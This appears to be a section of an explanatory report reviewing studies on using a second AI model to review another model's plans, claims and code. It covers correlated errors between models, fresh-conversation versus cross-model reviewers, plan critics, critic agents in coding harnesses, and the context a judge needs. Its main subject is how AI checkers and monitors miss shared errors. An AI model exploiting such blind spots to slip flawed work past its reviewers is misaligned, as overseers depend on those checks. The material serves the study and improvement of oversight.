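### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is useful if it rejects the plans that the first one got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. One of their sources was Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

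Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and on the larger leaderboard so did models with the same basic architecture. Even after the researchers controlled for these factors, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. The best models from two different companies may therefore share more mistakes than a buyer expects.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options tempt almost everyone, including people. Whatever their cause, shared errors mislead anyone who relies on the second model. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it credited wrong answers that it shared. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

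Checking a plan is a simpler choice, because each model either accepts it or rejects it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this case with pairs of models that judged the same list of true and false claims. If the two checkers accept shares f₁ and f₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)),

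where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With false positive rates of 10% and 5%, two independent checkers would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case it is 5%, and the less accurate checker then catches nothing that the better one misses.

The researchers tested 15 open models from five families. They took verdicts from the models' text and from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this share was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs.

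The formula explains why the lower correlation helped so little. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of invalid plans. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both false positive rates to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first checker's. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair.

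These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found the largest gains when the checker came from a different model family. But Lu's checkers read solutions written by other models, and a checker may be more likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had written, and did not test self-checking. Reviewing another model's plan is closer to Lu's experiment, although the formula applies to both.

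Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They showed each model two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their text verdicts were false, and the test could prove that 2% to 11% were false. A user could try the same with a plan by asking in separate conversations whether step 5 is possible and whether it is impossible. But the test detects nothing if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

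### A fresh conversation or a different model

A reviewer from another company usually hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, and it is also a different model from the author. Song (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two differences in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude and three other models reviewed the results under several conditions, including the ones below. The F1 scores measure how well the errors each reviewer reported matched the planted ones.

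| Reviewer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh conversation | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |

Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from Claude's review in a fresh conversation. Neither a fresh conversation nor a different model clearly improved a single review.

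Combining reviews from different models had a larger effect. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh reviews by Claude. However, GPT-5.4's review alone found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews, so much of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

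Of the 150 errors, 65 were missed by both Claude and GPT-5.4. If their misses had been independent, we would expect 54 shared misses, so here too the two models had some tendency to miss the same errors.

The scoring was also fairly crude. A program matched complaints to planted errors by line number and keywords, and counted complaints about real but unplanted errors as false alarms. The keywords came mostly from Korean text, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first round were in English, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. Song lists both problems as limitations.

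Using a different model as the reviewer can also introduce false alarms. In 136 of 1,995 false alarms, a reviewer from another company appeared to object that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer could reject a valid plan in the same way because the plan uses software released after the reviewer's training.

### A critic for household plans

The most impressive figures for a model that reviews plans are in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, who report up to 90% recall (the share of errors the critic finds) and 100% precision (the share of its objections that are right). The figures come from *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* by Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025). They used 100 episodes from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator, so the plans came from people and included their detours and slips.

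A critic model read the goal and the list of actions and flagged any action that was unnecessary, contradictory or missing. Another model then revised the list, and the two repeated this up to five times. The researchers compared the flags with errors that people had marked. The ranges below cover the four models that revised the lists.

| Critic | Errors found (recall) | Objections that were right (precision) |
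|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% |

The two headline figures come from different critics. o4-mini found 90% of the errors, but only 80% of its objections were right. DeepSeek-R1's objections were almost always right, but it missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best combination, finding 89% of the errors with 99% of its objections right. A simple set of hand-written rules found only 22% of the errors in a single pass.

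These rates apply to individual errors rather than whole plans. If a plan has three errors and the critic has an 89% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it misses at least one of them 30% of the time. Many of the errors were also harmless, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. Removing that action shortens the plan, but the plan may have worked with it. The published rates don't show how often the critic approved a plan that would have failed, which is the false positive rate an outsider would need.

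Hariharan and colleagues also report that 96.5% of the plans reached their final form within three rounds. This shows that the critic soon stopped producing objections, but not that the plans were right. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias and note that checks of this kind have no formal guarantee of soundness.

### Reviewers that can run their own tests

The best evidence for a separate reviewer comes from software. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding models as agents on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools and decides when the model has finished. The study compared 17 ways to organise the checking, which fall into four groups. The table gives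 the range of average improvements in each group, in percentage points.

| Check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, began in a fresh conversation with the task description and access to the agent's files. It could run programs but not change the work. It sent its findings to the agent, which made the repairs. This raised the total cost by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. When the harness used no critic and instead rejected the agent's work and told it to keep going, the cost rose by about 50–75%.

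In one task, the agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in a log file. It tested the pattern and declared the job finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent corrected the pattern. In another task, an agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program printed a minus sign where the original did not.

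These critics had an advantage over a model that only reads a plan, because a failed test is evidence that doesn't depend on the critic's judgement. A good simulator could give a reviewer of a robot's plan a similar advantage, but a reviewer can't test a plan for an office move by carrying it out first.

The critic's ability probably explains little of the gain, since the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, is cheaper than most of the agents it reviewed. Sharing a model family with the critic had no consistent effect either. Averaged over the four critic designs, the two Qwen agents gained about 15 and 10 points on Terminal-Bench, more than any other agent, but only 1 and 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the average was about 5. These comparisons are noisy, with only three runs per task. Qwen3.7-Max also improved on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, which may be partly because its runs without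 any check scored low by chance.

More reviews helped a little. With one critic and one round of review, agents solved 62.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. They solved 65.6% with two rounds and 66.1% with four. With four separate critics in a single round, they solved 65.8%. All four critics were copies of the same model, so they could easily miss the same errors.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents completed, not how often the critic's approval was right. If the critic misses a mistake, the agent is no worse off than without a review, and a false alarm may only waste time. A critic can therefore improve an agent's results even if its approval is too unreliable for an outsider to depend on.

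### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer can't find a conflict with a fact or rule it doesn't have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this matters by changing only the material shown to a judge model. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages, including one that gave a price range, but answered that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but identified the mistake when it also saw the passages.

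Using a better judge did not make up for the missing source document. Three judges, the most expensive costing at least ten times as much as the cheapest, scored 57–59% on human-labelled claims without the document and 78–80% with it. Guessing would score 50%.

Feedback from a poorly informed judge can also damage work that was fine. In another test, two small models wrote texts under constraints that a program could check, then revised them once with different kinds of feedback.

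| Feedback | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the text | 70% |
| Only the instruction to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of the constraints that failed | 90% |

With the uninformed judge, which was not given the task at all, each further round made the texts worse. That setup would be unusual in practice. But in a follow-up, the judge was given the user's request without the constraints, and its feedback harmed the texts nearly as much. A company can create this second situation if it gives its rules to the agent but forgets to give them to the reviewer.

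Song found a much smaller effect. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% with the original request and 32.1% without it, and the two Gemini models did slightly better without it. The likely reason is that many of the planted errors, such as false statements and contradictions, were visible in the work itself. The bad plan for the three blocks is different because a reviewer has to know that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up.

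However, the reviewer doesn't need every document. On answers based on retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues found that a reviewer given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its recall. Irrelevant material did more harm when it replaced the real source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

A reference answer was a poor substitute for the source when many different answers were acceptable. On news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary did no better than a judge given only the summary under review. A valid plan may also look quite different from a sample plan, so a sample could mislead a reviewer, who would be better off with the rules a plan must follow.

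The agent's own account of its work matters less. Zhang and colleagues found that showing the critic everything the agent had done brought no consistent benefit on the two coding benchmarks and made the critic 29–43% more expensive. In a separate set of visual tasks, human raters preferred the results when the critic had seen only the task and the agent's changes.

Kumar and colleagues also numbered the sentences in the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. This cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A reviewer of plans could cite the step, the rule and the fact behind each objection for a person to look up. The size of the benefit for plans is uncertain, because the experiments did not include plans and only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down beforehand and tested met their targets.

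In the kitchen example, the reviewer would need the user's rule about empty rooms and the fact that Anna is in the kitchen. The critic that let so many impossible actions through in the hidden-rule experiments was like a reviewer without Anna's location, because it could not query the state. Giving such a critic access to the current state would be an easy experiment, and might help more than replacing it with a stronger model.
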